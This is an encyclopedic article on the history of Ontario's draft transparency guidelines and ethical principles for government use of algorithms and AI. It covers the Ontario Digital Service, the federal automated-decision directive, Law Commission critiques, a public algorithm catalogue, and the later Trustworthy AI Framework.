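# Ontario's transparency guidelines for data-driven technology in government

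## Why Ontario began writing AI guidance, 2019 to 2020

Ontario's transparency guidelines were draft recommendations on what the provincial government should tell the public when its ministries use algorithms, automated decisions or artificial intelligence (AI). The Ontario Digital Service (ODS), a provincial government unit, published them in 2020 alongside a set of ethical principles. Ontario's ministries had no binding rules specific to AI at the time, so the drafts were the province's first attempt to explain what being open about these systems would involve. A binding directive on AI followed only in December 2024.

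### The Ontario Digital Service

Premier Kathleen Wynne's government launched the Ontario Digital Service (ODS) in 2017, after looking at central digital teams in London and Washington. Its head, Hillary Hartley, came from 18F, one of the American teams, and held the rank of deputy minister, the top civil service post in a ministry. In Think Digital's podcast episode *The End of the Ontario Digital Service and What it Means*, ODS co-founder Tanya Coyle recalls a start-up team of seven joining the twenty or so staff who ran the government's website.

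Much of the Ontario Digital Service's work with ministries was helping them rather than giving them orders. *Digital first plan to deliver simpler, faster, better services*, its 2021 web page, lists coaching, a user research lab and a place to build prototypes, along with a 13-point standard for good online services.

Hartley's stronger powers came with the other title, Chief Digital and Data Officer, which the province wrote into law in August 2019. Under the *Simpler, Faster, Better Services Act, 2019*, the officer sets standards for digital services and open data. Ministries must follow these standards once they are approved by the Management Board of Cabinet, the committee of ministers that oversees the government's own administration. If a ministry falls short, the officer may tell it how to fix the problem and may report it to the Management Board. There is no fine, and the officer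 cannot shut a system down. The standards may, however, require ministries to report publicly on how they develop and evaluate digital services. The ODS could arguably have used that provision to propose compulsory disclosure of AI, but it published drafts and asked for comments instead.

Reevely (2024), in *Ontario government disbands remnants of Ontario Digital Service*, reported on March 2024 memos that split what was left of the Ontario Digital Service (ODS) among parts of the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery. By then, reorganizations had reduced the ODS to a division under an assistant deputy minister, two management levels below where it started. It was gone about eight months before the binding directive took effect.

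### The vocabulary of the drafts

*Data-driven technology* is the ODS's broad term for algorithms, automated decision systems, machine learning (software that works out its own rules from past examples) and AI. For example, a ministry that receives more applications for a monthly social benefit than its caseworkers can read closely might buy software that compares each new application with thousands of old ones and scores how likely it is to contain an error. The Government of Ontario's *AI Principles*, the first version of the ethical principles, gave examples of data-driven technology but no definition, so the term's limits stayed vague.

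If the software refuses high-scoring applicants by itself, that is *automated decision-making*. The term also applies when a caseworker sees the score and then decides, because it covers technology that assists human judgement as well as technology that replaces it. If the term were narrower, officials could avoid telling the public about almost any system by describing it as mere support for a human.

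The terms *alpha* and *beta* come from software development. The same ministry might show a rough application form to a few applicants to see where they get stuck (the alpha), then open an improved form to many more people while still changing it (the beta). The ODS used the labels for policy documents. An alpha guideline was an early draft that the unit published for comment, and a beta was a later draft that was still open to change.

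### The data strategy consultation of 2019

The government began its public discussion of these problems with data in general. In June 2019 the Ministry of Government and Consumer Services set up a task force of outside experts on digital and data questions, and in July it opened a consultation on a provincial data strategy. It published three discussion papers that year, on public trust, the economic value of data, and better use of data inside government.

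The Government of Ontario's *Discussion paper 1* (2019) described many automated decision-making systems as a "black box", meaning that outsiders cannot see how the system gets from its data to its result, and said this makes discrimination hard to detect and combat. It gave the example of an algorithm that flags tax filers who may not be complying with the rules. If the algorithm gives too much weight to the size of a business, it will single out small firms for being small. The paper also said that machine learning systems can fail people without anyone intending it, because they optimize for the largest groups in their training data. A speech recognition program, for example, may not understand people with speech impediments.

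The officials said such systems were beginning to speed up administrative decisions, including those about eligibility for social programs. As a remedy, they mentioned algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured reviews of how a system might affect people, but conceded that there were "still few mature models to emulate".

The third paper was about linking databases across the province's 23 ministries, most of which shared little data with one another. AI could make this linking faster and larger in scale. In the paper, the Government of Ontario (2019) acknowledged that the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner had raised concerns about transparency, the profiling of individuals, and discrimination caused by inaccurate data or algorithms. The closest the government came in the papers to promising AI guidance was its statement that it was in the "early stages" of an AI strategy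 that would ensure transparency and accountability.

The consultation is weak evidence that the public had asked for the guidelines. Its first round ran from July 24 to September 6, 2019, with online comments and three meetings in Toronto: one with 16 technology executives, one with 41 people from civil society, universities and industry, and an evening session for the general public with 82 people. The Government of Ontario's *Data Strategy consultation*, which summarizes the responses, ranks the themes that participants raised most often. They wanted better education about data rights, stronger privacy law and protection against breaches. They also wanted transparency, but mostly from businesses, about how companies use, share and profit from personal data. Government algorithms are not among the leading themes. The first paper's focus on the data economy may have steered participants toward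 these themes.

More of the pressure for guidance seems to have come from a group of public servants. Hau, Bihari and Hashim, who worked on open data and digital policy in Ontario, two of them with the ODS or its head, have described how the group began. A few colleagues from different agencies met at a Toronto café after discovering that they were all dealing with machine learning in government. They set up a shared online workspace that week, and within a few weeks it had grown from five members to more than fifty. They worried about cases like the opaque sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin's state courts, which they linked to unchecked racial inequality. Their stated aim was to apply the principles of open data to algorithms and AI.

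Ontario already had an open data program that required ministries and agencies to make their data as open as possible. The Government of Ontario's *Summary* of its 2021–22 open government plan described the province's early AI work as an outgrowth of that program. According to the *Summary*, the AI work drew on a public open data event in 2019 and was posted in June 2020 on GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents. That origin probably explains why disclosure got its own document, since people who had spent years asking ministries to publish their datasets would naturally ask next what the ministries were doing with them.

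### A federal directive and no provincial one

Canada's federal government had meanwhile gone further with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect on April 1, 2019. Departments had a year to comply. The directive covered systems that departments developed or bought after April 1, 2020, if those systems made or recommended administrative decisions about clients, such as whether to grant a benefit.

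Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), the text as it stood that March, a department has to complete an algorithmic impact assessment before it puts a system to work, and publish the result. The assessment places the system on one of four levels, according to how seriously its decisions may affect people's rights, health or economic interests, or an ecosystem. The duties then rise with the level:

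- At level I, where decisions have little or no impact, the department need not give notice that it uses the system, and a list of frequently asked questions can be enough to explain common results.
- At level II it must give notice in plain language through every channel it uses, whether online, in person, by mail or by telephone.
- At levels III and IV it must also publish how the system works, how it supports the decision, the results of any reviews or audits, and a description of the training data. A human must make the final decision.

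Above the lowest level, a department that refuses someone a benefit or service must include a meaningful explanation with the refusal. The original directive did not cover national security systems, systems still in testing, or officers of Parliament such as the Auditor General. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also covers assessments related to a decision, and it now requires departments to publish expert reviews of systems above level I before launch.

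These federal rules did not apply to Ontario's government. A federal department that used software to score benefit applications had to tell applicants if the stakes were more than trivial, but an Ontario ministry using the same software had no such duty. *Regulating AI* (Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay, 2021), a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, the province's main law reform agency, found no comparable framework in Ontario or any other province. It called this an "extraordinary regulatory gap" because provinces, municipalities, police services and child welfare agencies were responsible for some of the most consequential potential uses.

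The gap was specific to AI, since Ontario's ministries still had to obey human rights law, the general rules of fair procedure, and privacy law, which required them to tell people how they intended to use their personal information. But people can hardly invoke these protections against a system they do not know exists. Thomas and colleagues pointed out that Canada had no central list of government AI systems, and that the public often learned of them through freedom of information requests, press reports or government procurement websites.

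The ODS knew the federal model well. In December 2019, the Law Commission of Ontario held a forum for more than 30 lawyers, officials, technologists and community organizations, where the ODS's open data lead, Amy Bihari, and an official from the federal Treasury Board Secretariat presented on regulatory efforts. The ODS's drafters wrote in their first ethical principles that the text complemented the federal principles by being more specific.

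### The workshops of late 2020

The Law Commission and the ODS then ran four workshops together in late 2020, where officials could work through what such rules would mean in practice. The workshops were not the reason the ODS began writing, because the early AI drafts had already been on GitHub for months.

The participants were government lawyers, policy staff, operational managers and technologists. They came from the provincial ministries responsible for transportation, finance, consumer services, the treasury and agriculture; the Anti-Racism Directorate; the federal government; the City of London, Ontario; and the Law Commission's advisory panel. The Law Commission does not mention benefit recipients or community groups among the participants, although public participation was one of the themes discussed.

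The group followed an invented system for deciding eligibility for social benefits through four stages:

1. development and design
2. implementation
3. evaluation
4. legal challenges

Ending on legal challenges was useful because it made the participants consider what a refused applicant or a judge would want to know about decisions officials had made much earlier. They also discussed disclosure, bias, public participation and due process (a person's right to fair treatment when the government decides their case).

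The Law Commission of Ontario published the results in March 2021 as *Legal Issues and Government AI Development*. According to Law Times' *Law Commission of Ontario releases report on AI and automated decision-making systems*, one of the report's eight main insights was the need for better disclosure, transparency and accountability. Others included the need for clear legal rules, rules that suit their context, a wide range of expertise throughout a system's life, and evaluation for bias and its effects on vulnerable communities.

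This describes a need for disclosure more than it specifies what to disclose. The Law Commission's own position, published a month later in *Regulating AI*, was much more exact. It said governments should disclose that a system exists, along with a broad range of the data, tools and processes behind it, and should have to keep public AI registers. Thomas and colleagues also reported obstacles that workshop participants had raised, including competing pressures, tight timelines, imperfect data and unclear legal rules. They judged these difficulties real but "not insurmountable".

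### Guideline, directive and statute

The guidance was not binding, which limited what it could change. In its alpha principles, the ODS wrote "we encourage you to adopt as much of the principles as possible", and a ministry could adopt none of them without breaking a rule. In 2021, Ontario made a commitment titled *Guide implementation of Ontario’s Alpha Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance through public consultation* to the Open Government Partnership, an international body for open government. In it, the province wrote that it had "no official guidance" on such technology and that its drafts lacked a clear plan for implementation.

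A cabinet directive is an instruction from ministers to the bodies they control, which in Ontario are generally ministries and provincial agencies. Officials have to comply, but only the government itself enforces the directive. Under the federal directive, the Treasury Board may likewise respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows, against an institution or an individual. An applicant who challenges a refusal in court will mostly have to rely on general law, such as the duty of fair procedure. Cabinet can also rewrite a directive without the legislature's approval.

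A statute needs a vote of the legislature, and it can apply well beyond the ministries. The 2019 Act on digital services, for instance, allows regulations for municipalities, school boards and universities. The legislature may provide for penalties, appeals or an independent regulator when a statute is breached, or for very little. Under the 2019 Act, a ministry that ignores a digital standard risks a report to the Management Board. In its *LCO Submission to Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), the Law Commission of Ontario argued for comprehensive legislation because changes to the rules would then have to pass legislative and public review.

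Ontario still had reason to start with a guideline in 2020. The federal directive had only just come into full effect, so there was little experience to learn from, and the ODS could revise a draft on GitHub far more easily than the legislature could amend an Act. Thomas and colleagues thought ethical guidelines could supplement binding law but were not enough on their own, because they tend to be vague and rely on voluntary compliance.

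## What the guidelines asked ministries to disclose, 2020 to early 2021

The ODS posted its *Transparency Guidelines for Data-Driven Technology in Government* on GitHub in 2020. The companion ethical principles and other accounts from the time make the guidelines' purpose clear enough, but they do not set out the individual recommendations, such as what a ministry should publish, when, and which official should do it. The first ethical principle comes closest to stating them, and it refers readers to the guidelines for more detail.

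Thomas and colleagues listed the guidelines among laws and policies that contain no definition of AI. In its 2021 commitment to the Open Government Partnership, the province wrote that it had released the guidelines in alpha, and that it had a beta of the ethical principles but had not yet released it. The guidelines were therefore still an early draft more than a year after the ODS posted them. On the Government of Ontario's *Government data* page in September 2021, officials invited readers to follow a link to the "AI guidelines" and find out "how we ensure ethical and transparent use" of AI and algorithms, but no ministry had to follow the drafts.

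### The "transparent and explainable" principle

Under the heading "Transparent and Explainable", the Government of Ontario called for "transparent and responsible disclosure" about AI, automated decisions and machine learning, so that people could understand the outcomes and "discuss, challenge and improve them". It reasoned that people cannot hold anyone to account for algorithms they don't know about, and it was particularly concerned about historically disadvantaged groups. It also wanted explanations that ordinary people could follow, "not just the technical or research community". It referred readers to the guidelines at this point, so they presumably covered plain-language explanation.

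Where a system makes decisions about individuals, the guidelines asked more specifically that a person be able to get "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Much of this wording matches the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, and the drafters wrote that they had studied ethical principles from the EU. But the European law gives people a right to this information when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects, while the Ontario guidelines say only that it "should be available".

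To follow the principle, a ministry that buys software to score benefit applications for likely errors would announce that it scores them and explain in ordinary words what a score does. An applicant the software refused could also find out, for example, that a mismatch between her rent and her address had raised her score, and that the software refuses anyone above a certain score. The principle doesn't specify how she would find this out, so the ministry could put the reasons in her refusal letter or wait for her to ask.

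Some of the other five principles affect how much use a person could make of the disclosed information. The accountability principle called for each ministry to identify a person, group or organization that would answer for a system's outcomes before the system went into use. It also called for periodic peer review or audits to catch bias, and a process for redress. The remaining principles covered fairness and human rights, safety, human-centred design, and whether a system suits its sector. The guidelines described their definitions of "good and fair" as "intentionally vague", so that designers and developers would think about everyone a system might affect.

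### The intended users

The guidelines addressed "designers, policy makers and developers". In the benefits example, policy makers would decide whether to score applications, designers would decide what applicants and caseworkers see, and developers would build the scoring software or adapt a purchased product. A good public explanation needs information from all three groups, since a developer may know which facts raise a score but not how caseworkers use the score.

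The accountability principle assigned responsibility to the "organizations and individuals" that develop, deploy or operate a system, which could mean almost anyone involved, including a supplier. None of them clearly had the job of publishing the explanation. The federal directive, by contrast, made the assistant deputy minister in charge of a program responsible for its impact assessment.

According to the Law Commission of Ontario's *Project Purpose* page, the ODS's responsibilities included facilitating the development of AI within the provincial government. It was therefore asking for openness from teams whose work it was also supposed to support.

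The public servants behind the early work saw informality as an advantage. *It takes a village to foster responsible AI in government*, by Hau, Bihari and Hashim, describes colleagues sharing draft documents and visiting one another's committees without a formal collaboration, so they did not have to seek approvals. They heard about AI pilots under way and about teams that had considered AI and decided against it, and these stories helped shape their approach to ethical use. This was probably a good way to learn quickly what ministries were doing, but participation was voluntary, and a team that preferred to keep its system quiet had no reason to join.

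### What reviewers said about the drafts

The ODS published the comments it received on GitHub, after summarizing them and removing the contributors' names. Most are about the ethical principles, but several directly concern disclosure.

One reviewer complained that the drafters had neither spelled out nor defined the abbreviations AI and ML (machine learning). The feedback also included a request for definitions of "transparent" and "explainable". Clear definitions mattered because a ministry has to know whether its software is AI to know whether it should disclose it.

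A reviewer raised the harder question of whether computing a risk score for an individual is an automated decision. The reviewer did not answer it, but noted that people building systems would need an answer to know whether the principles applied to them. Without one, a ministry could avoid the principles by describing its scoring software as mere support for a caseworker. The federal directive largely prevented this by covering technology that assists human judgement.

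Thomas and colleagues took up the same problem in April 2021, using a list from federal officials of what a system might do, from showing an official relevant information, through matching data and generating scores, to making the final decision. They argued that any regulatory definition must include scoring and data matching, because some of the most controversial systems in the world do nothing more. Their examples included tools for detecting fraud, predicting crime and assessing the risk of child abuse. This seems right, since a caseworker with hundreds of files will naturally look hardest at the ones with high scores. But a definition can also be too broad. New York City's task force on automated decisions failed to agree on one, partly because some members feared that it would cover internet searches and spreadsheets.

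Another reviewer noticed that the drafters had promised information only for decisions "about humans", which might lead officials to think that decisions about companies were exempt. The promise would then not cover the province's own 2019 example of a harmful algorithm, which singled out small firms for tax compliance checks. A reviewer, possibly the same one, suggested that an explanation "should be provided", where the drafters had written only that information "should be available". The change would help refused applicants, who would not have to know that they could ask for an explanation.

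There were doubts about accountability too:

- The drafters had described redress as a way to understand a decision better, and a reviewer asked whether people could also challenge it.
- The drafters wanted "periodic" audits without saying how often.
- A reviewer wanted them to name an individual, such as the head of a department, because members of an organization may each assume that the job belongs to someone else.
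- It was unclear whether the "user" in the principles was the official who operates a system, the person whose data goes into it, or someone typing questions to a chatbot.

One comment proposed that officials start from a clear user need and public benefit, and publish both. The proposal drew on the AI principles of the Digital Nations, a group of governments that cooperate on digital services. It would have added a new item to what ministries disclose, so that the public could judge whether a ministry should be using a system at all, as well as how it works.

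A reviewer saw overlap between the two documents but no contradictions, and wondered why the ODS kept them separate. Historically, this is probably because the work began in open data. A practical argument for separating them is that a ministry can publish a description of a ten-year-old system right away, while making the system fairer may require a redesign. But an official given two optional documents may well read only one.

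### The public catalogue and the courthouse tool

Ontario was meanwhile disclosing some of its tools in a public catalogue on its open data website. Thomas and colleagues counted eight in March 2021, including a COVID-19 self-assessment tool, a screening tool for people entering courthouses, and several tools from the Ministry of Agriculture, Food and Rural Affairs. In the catalogue's introduction, which they quote, the government wrote that it was giving "public notice" of its use of AI so that people could discuss whether a use was appropriate, what recourse was available, and what needed to improve.

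The entries for the two COVID-19 tools show what Ontario disclosed while the guidelines were in draft. They do not mention the guidelines, and nothing in them indicates that the guidelines prescribed their format.

The *COVID-19 Courthouse Screening Tool* entry from the Ontario Digital Service (ODS) has five descriptive fields. Under "purpose", the ODS described a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. People could answer for themselves or someone else. They then learned whether it was safe to enter a courthouse and what to do next, and could show the result on a phone or print it. The description is clear and useful, but it omits the source of the health rules behind the questions. The ODS did give a source for the self-assessment tool, whose recommendations came from the province's Chief Medical Officer of Health.

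Under "reach", the ODS explained that the tool was part of the plan for reopening courthouses. People could complete the screening before going to court and had to show the result to get in. Paper versions in several languages were available at the courthouse. This is probably the most valuable part of the entry, because visitors learn that screening is compulsory and can be done without a phone. The field contains no estimate of how many people would use the tool.

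In the single sentence of the "potential impacts" field, the ODS acknowledged that decisions based on the tool's results "can impact the access to courthouses". That access can matter a great deal to someone with a hearing that morning. The ODS did not discuss what would happen if an incorrect result kept someone out, or whether that person could ask for a review. The catalogue format has no field for recourse, although the government had said it wanted people to discuss recourse.

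Under "internal use policies", the Ontario Digital Service (ODS) wrote that the tool was for public use and played no part in "internal decision or policy making". This seems to conflict with the "reach" field, since somebody at the courthouse door evidently had to act on the result. Perhaps the ODS did not count letting a person into a building as an internal decision. The same sentence appears in its entry for the *COVID-19 Self-Assessment Tool*, where it fits better because people were free to ignore that tool's advice.

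The technical description is the weakest part. The ODS wrote that it had built the tool with Gatsby, "a React-based, GraphQL powered static site generator", which enabled "blistering performance and simple deployments". Gatsby is software for making web pages that load quickly. The description explained how the ODS had built the pages, but not which answers would keep a person out of court. The ODS used the same description for the self-assessment tool. It also linked to the code on GitHub, where a programmer could look for the screening rules, but the principles were meant to provide explanations for non-programmers.

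The administrative details at the bottom of the entry list the Ontario Digital Service as the maintainer, so in this case the unit that wrote the guidance was describing its own product. The ministry contact was Finance, which does not run the courts. The entry was last validated on August 24, 2020, with updates "as required", so a reader in March 2021 could not tell from it whether the description still matched the tool.

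It is also doubtful whether the courthouse tool was AI, although the catalogue labels it that way. In the catalogue's introduction, the government described AI as technology that can learn and develop solutions "without human intervention", and nothing in the entry suggests that the decision tree learned anything. The broad label did the public no harm, since a simple questionnaire can keep a person out of a building as effectively as a complicated model can. But because definitions were missing, another team could reasonably have left an equally simple tool out of the catalogue.

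Both COVID-19 tools were easy to disclose because anyone who fills in an online questionnaire already knows it exists. A benefits applicant may never suspect that software has scored her file. Disclosing that kind of software takes more willingness, and these two entries are not evidence that a ministry would have done it.

### Voluntary or mandatory disclosure

Thomas and colleagues called Ontario's catalogue "less well-known but more important" than the joint model from Amsterdam and Helsinki, the best-known AI register at the time. They considered it a good start and a sign of real commitment to transparency. They also praised its summaries as easy to read, and reprinted the courthouse entry as their example. The paragraph about Gatsby is harder to read than that praise suggests.

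Their main objection was that no ministry had to contribute, so they wanted registers to be mandatory. Because the list was voluntary, nobody outside government could tell whether its eight entries were nearly everything Ontario used or a small and harmless part of it.

Thomas and colleagues list the usual reasons for preferring flexible guidance: detailed rules may discourage investment and innovation, the technology may change faster than the rules can, and it may be too soon to legislate. They add that some supporters simply want to avoid regulation. The Government of Ontario presented its own principles as a way to create "clarity rather than barriers for innovation", and its drafters pointed out that algorithms differ by sector and by user. A crop tool, for example, does not need the same explanation as a benefits score. The government kept to this approach in the beta version of the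 principles. In the introduction on its *Ontario’s Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (AI) Framework* page, it encourages organizations to consider "to what degree" they can adopt the principles, a softer request than the alpha version's appeal to adopt as much as possible.

Critics cited by Thomas and colleagues have called such guidance "ethics washing", meaning that a government gets credit for good intentions while nothing restrains it. That seems harsh for Ontario, where the ODS published real entries and unflattering comments on its own drafts. Still, the arguments for flexibility mostly concern how a ministry should design or explain a system. They are much weaker as reasons to let it hide the system's existence, because a short public entry takes little work and does not stop anyone from changing the technology later.

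Ontario also had a working precedent for an AI register in its Open Data Directive, which required each ministry to make an inventory of its datasets, contribute it to a public list for the whole government, and keep it up to date. The Chief Digital and Data Officer coordinated the list and set common standards for describing its contents. Thomas and colleagues suggested that an AI register could adopt a similar format. Without a register, a ministry had to list its data on benefit applications, for example, but didn't have to list any software that scored them.

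They wanted registers to contain far more than the courthouse entry did. For systems with significant effects, they recommended that governments disclose:

- the training data, and the outcome data used to check the tool
- the policies and criteria for design and testing
- the factors a tool uses and the weight of each
- the thresholds that separate, for example, a high score from a low one
- what the tool forecasts, and over what period
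- the results of evaluations

They also wanted governments to post impact assessments on the register. Their model was a Washington State bill, one version of which would have required the state's Chief Privacy Officer to prepare a yearly inventory of all automated decision systems in state agencies. Each entry would have recorded the system's vendor, whether an independent party had tested it for bias, and whether the people it affected were told how to contest a decision. Such an entry would have been more useful to someone a system had wrongly turned away.

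Many officials had told the Law Commission that they were wary of full disclosure, especially of source code. If the benefits ministry published every factor and weight, some applicants could adjust their answers to stay below the threshold. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged this worry about "gaming" but still supported broad and mandatory disclosure of data. They suggested that the amount of information could vary with the risk, and that there might be little need to publish anything about a system that affects nobody's rights or interests.

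## How the guidelines led into the Trustworthy AI Framework, 2021 to 2023

In April 2021, while the Law Commission was arguing for compulsory disclosure, the province was still planning to improve its voluntary guidance. *Ontario's Digital and Data Strategy*, published on April 30, included one paragraph on AI among its plans for broadband, digital identity and online services. It promised a framework for responsible AI, with "beta" guidelines and principles to follow that spring.

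That spring, the government consulted the public instead of releasing a beta. From May 7 to June 4, it asked what should go into the Trustworthy AI Framework, its planned policies and rules on government AI.

### The three draft commitments

The consultation was built around three commitments:

- **No AI in secret:** people would know when, why and how the government uses algorithms, and what their rights are if harm occurs.
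- **AI use Ontarians can trust:** the government would have rules and tools for using algorithms safely, based on risk.
- **AI that serves all Ontarians:** people would benefit from AI that respects individual rights and reflects the province's diverse communities.

Each commitment came with three possible actions, which people could rank in an online survey. In the Government of Ontario's *Consultation* (2021), a web page that it later updated with the results, the actions under "No AI in secret" appear in the order respondents preferred:

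1. Give people rights to address bias in AI, such as a right to plain language, a right to contest a decision and a right to opt out.
2. Be fully transparent when algorithms deal with the public, for example through rules that require officials to tell people that an algorithm has made a decision about them.
3. Explain how the province collects data for algorithms, perhaps in the notices it already gives when it collects personal information.

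The three actions went further than the alpha principles in some ways. They included a right to contest a decision, whereas redress in the alpha version was only meant to help a person understand one. They also included a right to opt out, which the alpha text lacked. The second action would have required officials to give notice, so a benefits applicant would not have had to guess that software had scored her file. However, the three actions did not include the alpha text's most specific provision, for information about the logic of a decision and its likely consequences, though the right to plain language might have covered it.

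The ranking is weak evidence of what the public wanted, because respondents could only order three options that the government wrote. None of the three was a public list of AI systems, although participants asked for one in their comments. According to the Open Government Partnership's *Action plan* (2021), which Ontario wrote and submitted that September, 30 groups took part and there were five public meetings. The province acknowledged that it had failed to reach some populations.

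### What the replies asked for

Patricia Kosseim, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, supported the commitments but found them too general. In *IPC Comments on the Ontario Government's Consultation on Ontario's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), she first asked what the framework would cover, since the government used "AI" and "algorithm" interchangeably. A ministry that checks benefit applications against fixed criteria, for example, is probably using an algorithm but not AI. Under a framework limited to AI, it could refuse applicants without telling them it had used an algorithm. Kosseim saw a case for a broad scope, because a person's rights should not depend on which technology made the decision, but she also saw that rules for a narrower set of systems can be more specific.

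It was equally unclear which institutions the framework would bind. Hospitals and universities are not ministries, but a Toronto hospital was using machine learning to predict emergency visits, and universities were using software to watch students during remote exams. Kosseim also asked about systems the public never sees, such as those for planning or cybersecurity, where some secrecy may be justified.

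Her most useful objection was that the first proposed action gave people rights only against *biased* decisions, when decisions can also be wrong because of bad data, faulty software or an unsuitable method. An applicant whose rent the ministry has recorded incorrectly needs to be able to contest the result whether or not anyone can show bias. The government's drafts were inconsistent on this point, because the description of success under the same commitment included a right to contest a decision "if an error is made".

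Kosseim wanted the government to publish the purpose of each system and to show publicly whether the system achieved it. If it didn't, she thought people should be able to call for its end. She called knowing that a system exists "only a first step". She also proposed a separate commitment on accountability, including a safe channel for whistleblowers and an official in each institution whom the public could contact about AI.

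The Law Commission of Ontario, in *Ontario's Trustworthy AI Framework* (2021), was more concerned with making the rules binding. It repeated its call for mandatory AI registers and published impact assessments, and it wanted the whole framework set out in legislation that would apply to municipalities, agencies, courts and tribunals. It also asked the province not to buy or use any high-risk AI until the framework was complete. Its list of high-risk uses included decisions on government benefits and fraud detection, so the benefits ministry would have had to stop using its scoring software in the meantime. The pause would have been long, since Ontario's first binding directive on AI took effect more than three years later. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA, 2021) also asked for an enforceable legal framework.

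The government repeated some of the Law Commission's reasoning but left out its conclusion. The government's summary of feedback on "No AI in secret" begins with an unattributed quotation on why disclosure matters for public confidence and fair procedure. The quotation comes almost word for word from the Law Commission's submission, where it supports the recommendation for *mandatory* registers and impact assessments. Below the quotation, the government wrote only that a list or inventory "would help people understand what AI use really looks like".

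Police use was another gap. The Law Commission wanted the framework to cover facial recognition, predictive policing and tools that inform bail or sentencing decisions, and it pointed out that the federal directive left out criminal justice. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, raised the same problem, using the example of Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of images of people without their consent. Reevely (2021) reported in *To set rules for AI in government* that the Ontario Provincial Police and the Toronto police had both used its software. Scassa thought that, at best, the senior officers who might have reported this did not know about it. If so, an institution has to find out what its own staff are using before it can keep a promise of "no AI in secret".

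Scassa also asked whether the rules would cover contractors, such as a recruitment firm that used AI to choose candidates for a department. A dispute over such a case had already arisen under the federal directive. Participants in Ontario's consultation wanted the government's rules to bind companies that provide services for it, according to the government's summary. Niraj Bhargava, the head of an AI consultancy, told Reevely that the province could write transparency requirements into its procurement documents, though some suppliers might then prefer not to bid.

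### The Digital and Data Directive of 2021

Ontario's written rules already included a limited duty to list algorithms. In January 2021 the province had replaced its open data rules with a broader directive, *Ontario's Digital and Data Directive, 2021*, which bound ministries and provincial agencies. The directive defined a "data asset" as a structured set of data together with what is needed to manage and use it, including algorithms and computational models that inform government decisions. Ministries and agencies had to inventory all these assets, even those they could not release, and describe each asset's "nature, purpose and use". They could leave an asset out only in exceptional cases, such as where the law prevented them from disclosing it.

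This complicates the account by Thomas and colleagues, who described contributions to the algorithm catalogue as voluntary in April 2021. That September, the province wrote in a second commitment, published as the Open Government Partnership's *People Focused Refinement of Ontario's Artificial Intelligence and Algorithms Inventory*, that the directive and the 2019 Act required the entries. If so, the benefits ministry had to list its scoring software after all. But the definition mentions algorithms only as part of a data asset, so a ministry could have assumed that listing its dataset of applications was enough. The catalogue still had only eight AI entries in September, so the new duty had little visible effect.

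This directive does not mention AI or either of the ODS drafts. It gives refused applicants no explanation or redress, and it makes no one answerable for an algorithm's results. However, the Government of Ontario wrote in its summary of the action plan that its early AI work led to the expansion of the open data directive. The documented connection between the drafts and the directive therefore covers the general idea of listing algorithms, but not the drafts' specific recommendations. The catalogue entries also followed a template of "recommended disclosure elements for AI". The transparency guidelines are a plausible source for these elements, but the province did not name a source.

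### The four milestones

Ontario's main commitment to the Open Government Partnership was to work out with the public how to put the AI guidance into practice. It ran from September 2021 to April 2022 and had four milestones. The Open Government Partnership records no result for any of them, so the outcome must be inferred from other evidence.

1. **Publish the beta ethical principles on GitHub.** The province did publish a beta, but apparently on its own website. In late May 2024 the Government of Ontario's GitHub account still described the principles there as "alpha". The deadline was October 2022, six months after the whole commitment was supposed to end, which may be a slip for October 2021.
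2. **Amend existing rules to include the guidance, by December 2021.** The Digital and Data Directive cannot count, because the province had issued it eight months before the commitment began. There is no sign of a later amendment in that period.
3. **Consult the public on both documents, from November 2021 to January 2022.** The province planned surveys and focus groups. The only consultation that the Government of Ontario lists on its framework page is the one from the previous May and June.
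4. **Create an adoption plan, by April 2022.** In May 2023, when public watchdogs were calling for stronger rules, a ministry spokesperson told Global News that the government was still developing the framework.

Ontario seems to have completed none of the four commitments as written, although it partly met the first. The plan named a community group, the GO Open Data Association, as independent monitor, but the Open Government Partnership's records contain no assessment by the group. The Partnership still describes the province as "currently implementing" the 2021–22 commitments on its page *Ontario, Canada*.

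The promised rules were late too. In his September 2021 article, Reevely expected them that fall. In the message introducing the action plan, the responsible minister had promised the ethical principles and more information about an AI inventory by the end of the year. A risk assessment model and ways for people to challenge AI decisions were to follow.

### Which document became a beta

Only one of the two ODS documents, the ethical principles, seems to have moved from alpha to beta, although the April 2021 strategy can be read as saying that both did. In September 2021 the guidelines were still an alpha and the beta principles had not been released. The beta principles later appeared on the web page for the Trustworthy AI Framework. The surviving copy of that page mentions books from 2022, so it dates from that year at the earliest, but the principles may have been posted before then.

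The changes to the introduction were modest. The drafters replaced "data-driven" technologies with "data-enhanced" technologies, added New Zealand and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to the sources they had studied, and removed the reference to the transparency guidelines.

The guidelines stayed on GitHub. As of late May 2024, the last change to their repository (the folder that holds a project's files) was on June 23, 2021. This was probably housekeeping, since someone updated five of the government's repositories, including one for posters, within five minutes that day. There is no record of a beta version or a formal withdrawal, and the province went on to other documents.

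### The expert working group

By the date of that copy of the page, the government also had an AI Expert Working Group to advise it on the framework. Scassa, who had criticized the consultation's vague scope, chaired the group. The other eight members included academics, an intellectual property lawyer, the head of a standards body, and executives from an AI research institute and technology companies. The government wrote that it was also engaging with civil society, but none of the members' biographies lists a role in a group for benefit recipients or others whom such systems might affect.

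The Law Commission had asked in 2021 for an expert task force to help turn the commitments into legislation. The working group resembles that task force, but it had a different job, and the government did not present it as a response to the request. The Law Commission was still pressing for a statute when it later made 19 recommendations on government AI, which Law Times' *Report includes 19 recommendations to address 'bias' in Ontario government AI systems* summarizes.

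### From "challenge" to "learn more"

The names of the three commitments have hardly changed since 2021, but the promises under them have. The difference is clearest in the first and third:

| Version | No AI in secret | AI that serves all |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments at the launch, May 2021 | People know when, why and how the government uses algorithms, and their rights if harm occurs | People benefit from AI rooted in individual rights |
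| Descriptions of success in the same consultation | People have a right to contest a decision if there is an error | People can use an alternative process if they want to |
| Framework page before the 2024 directive | The government provides a clear understanding of how and when it uses AI | Processes will be in place to "challenge decisions" |
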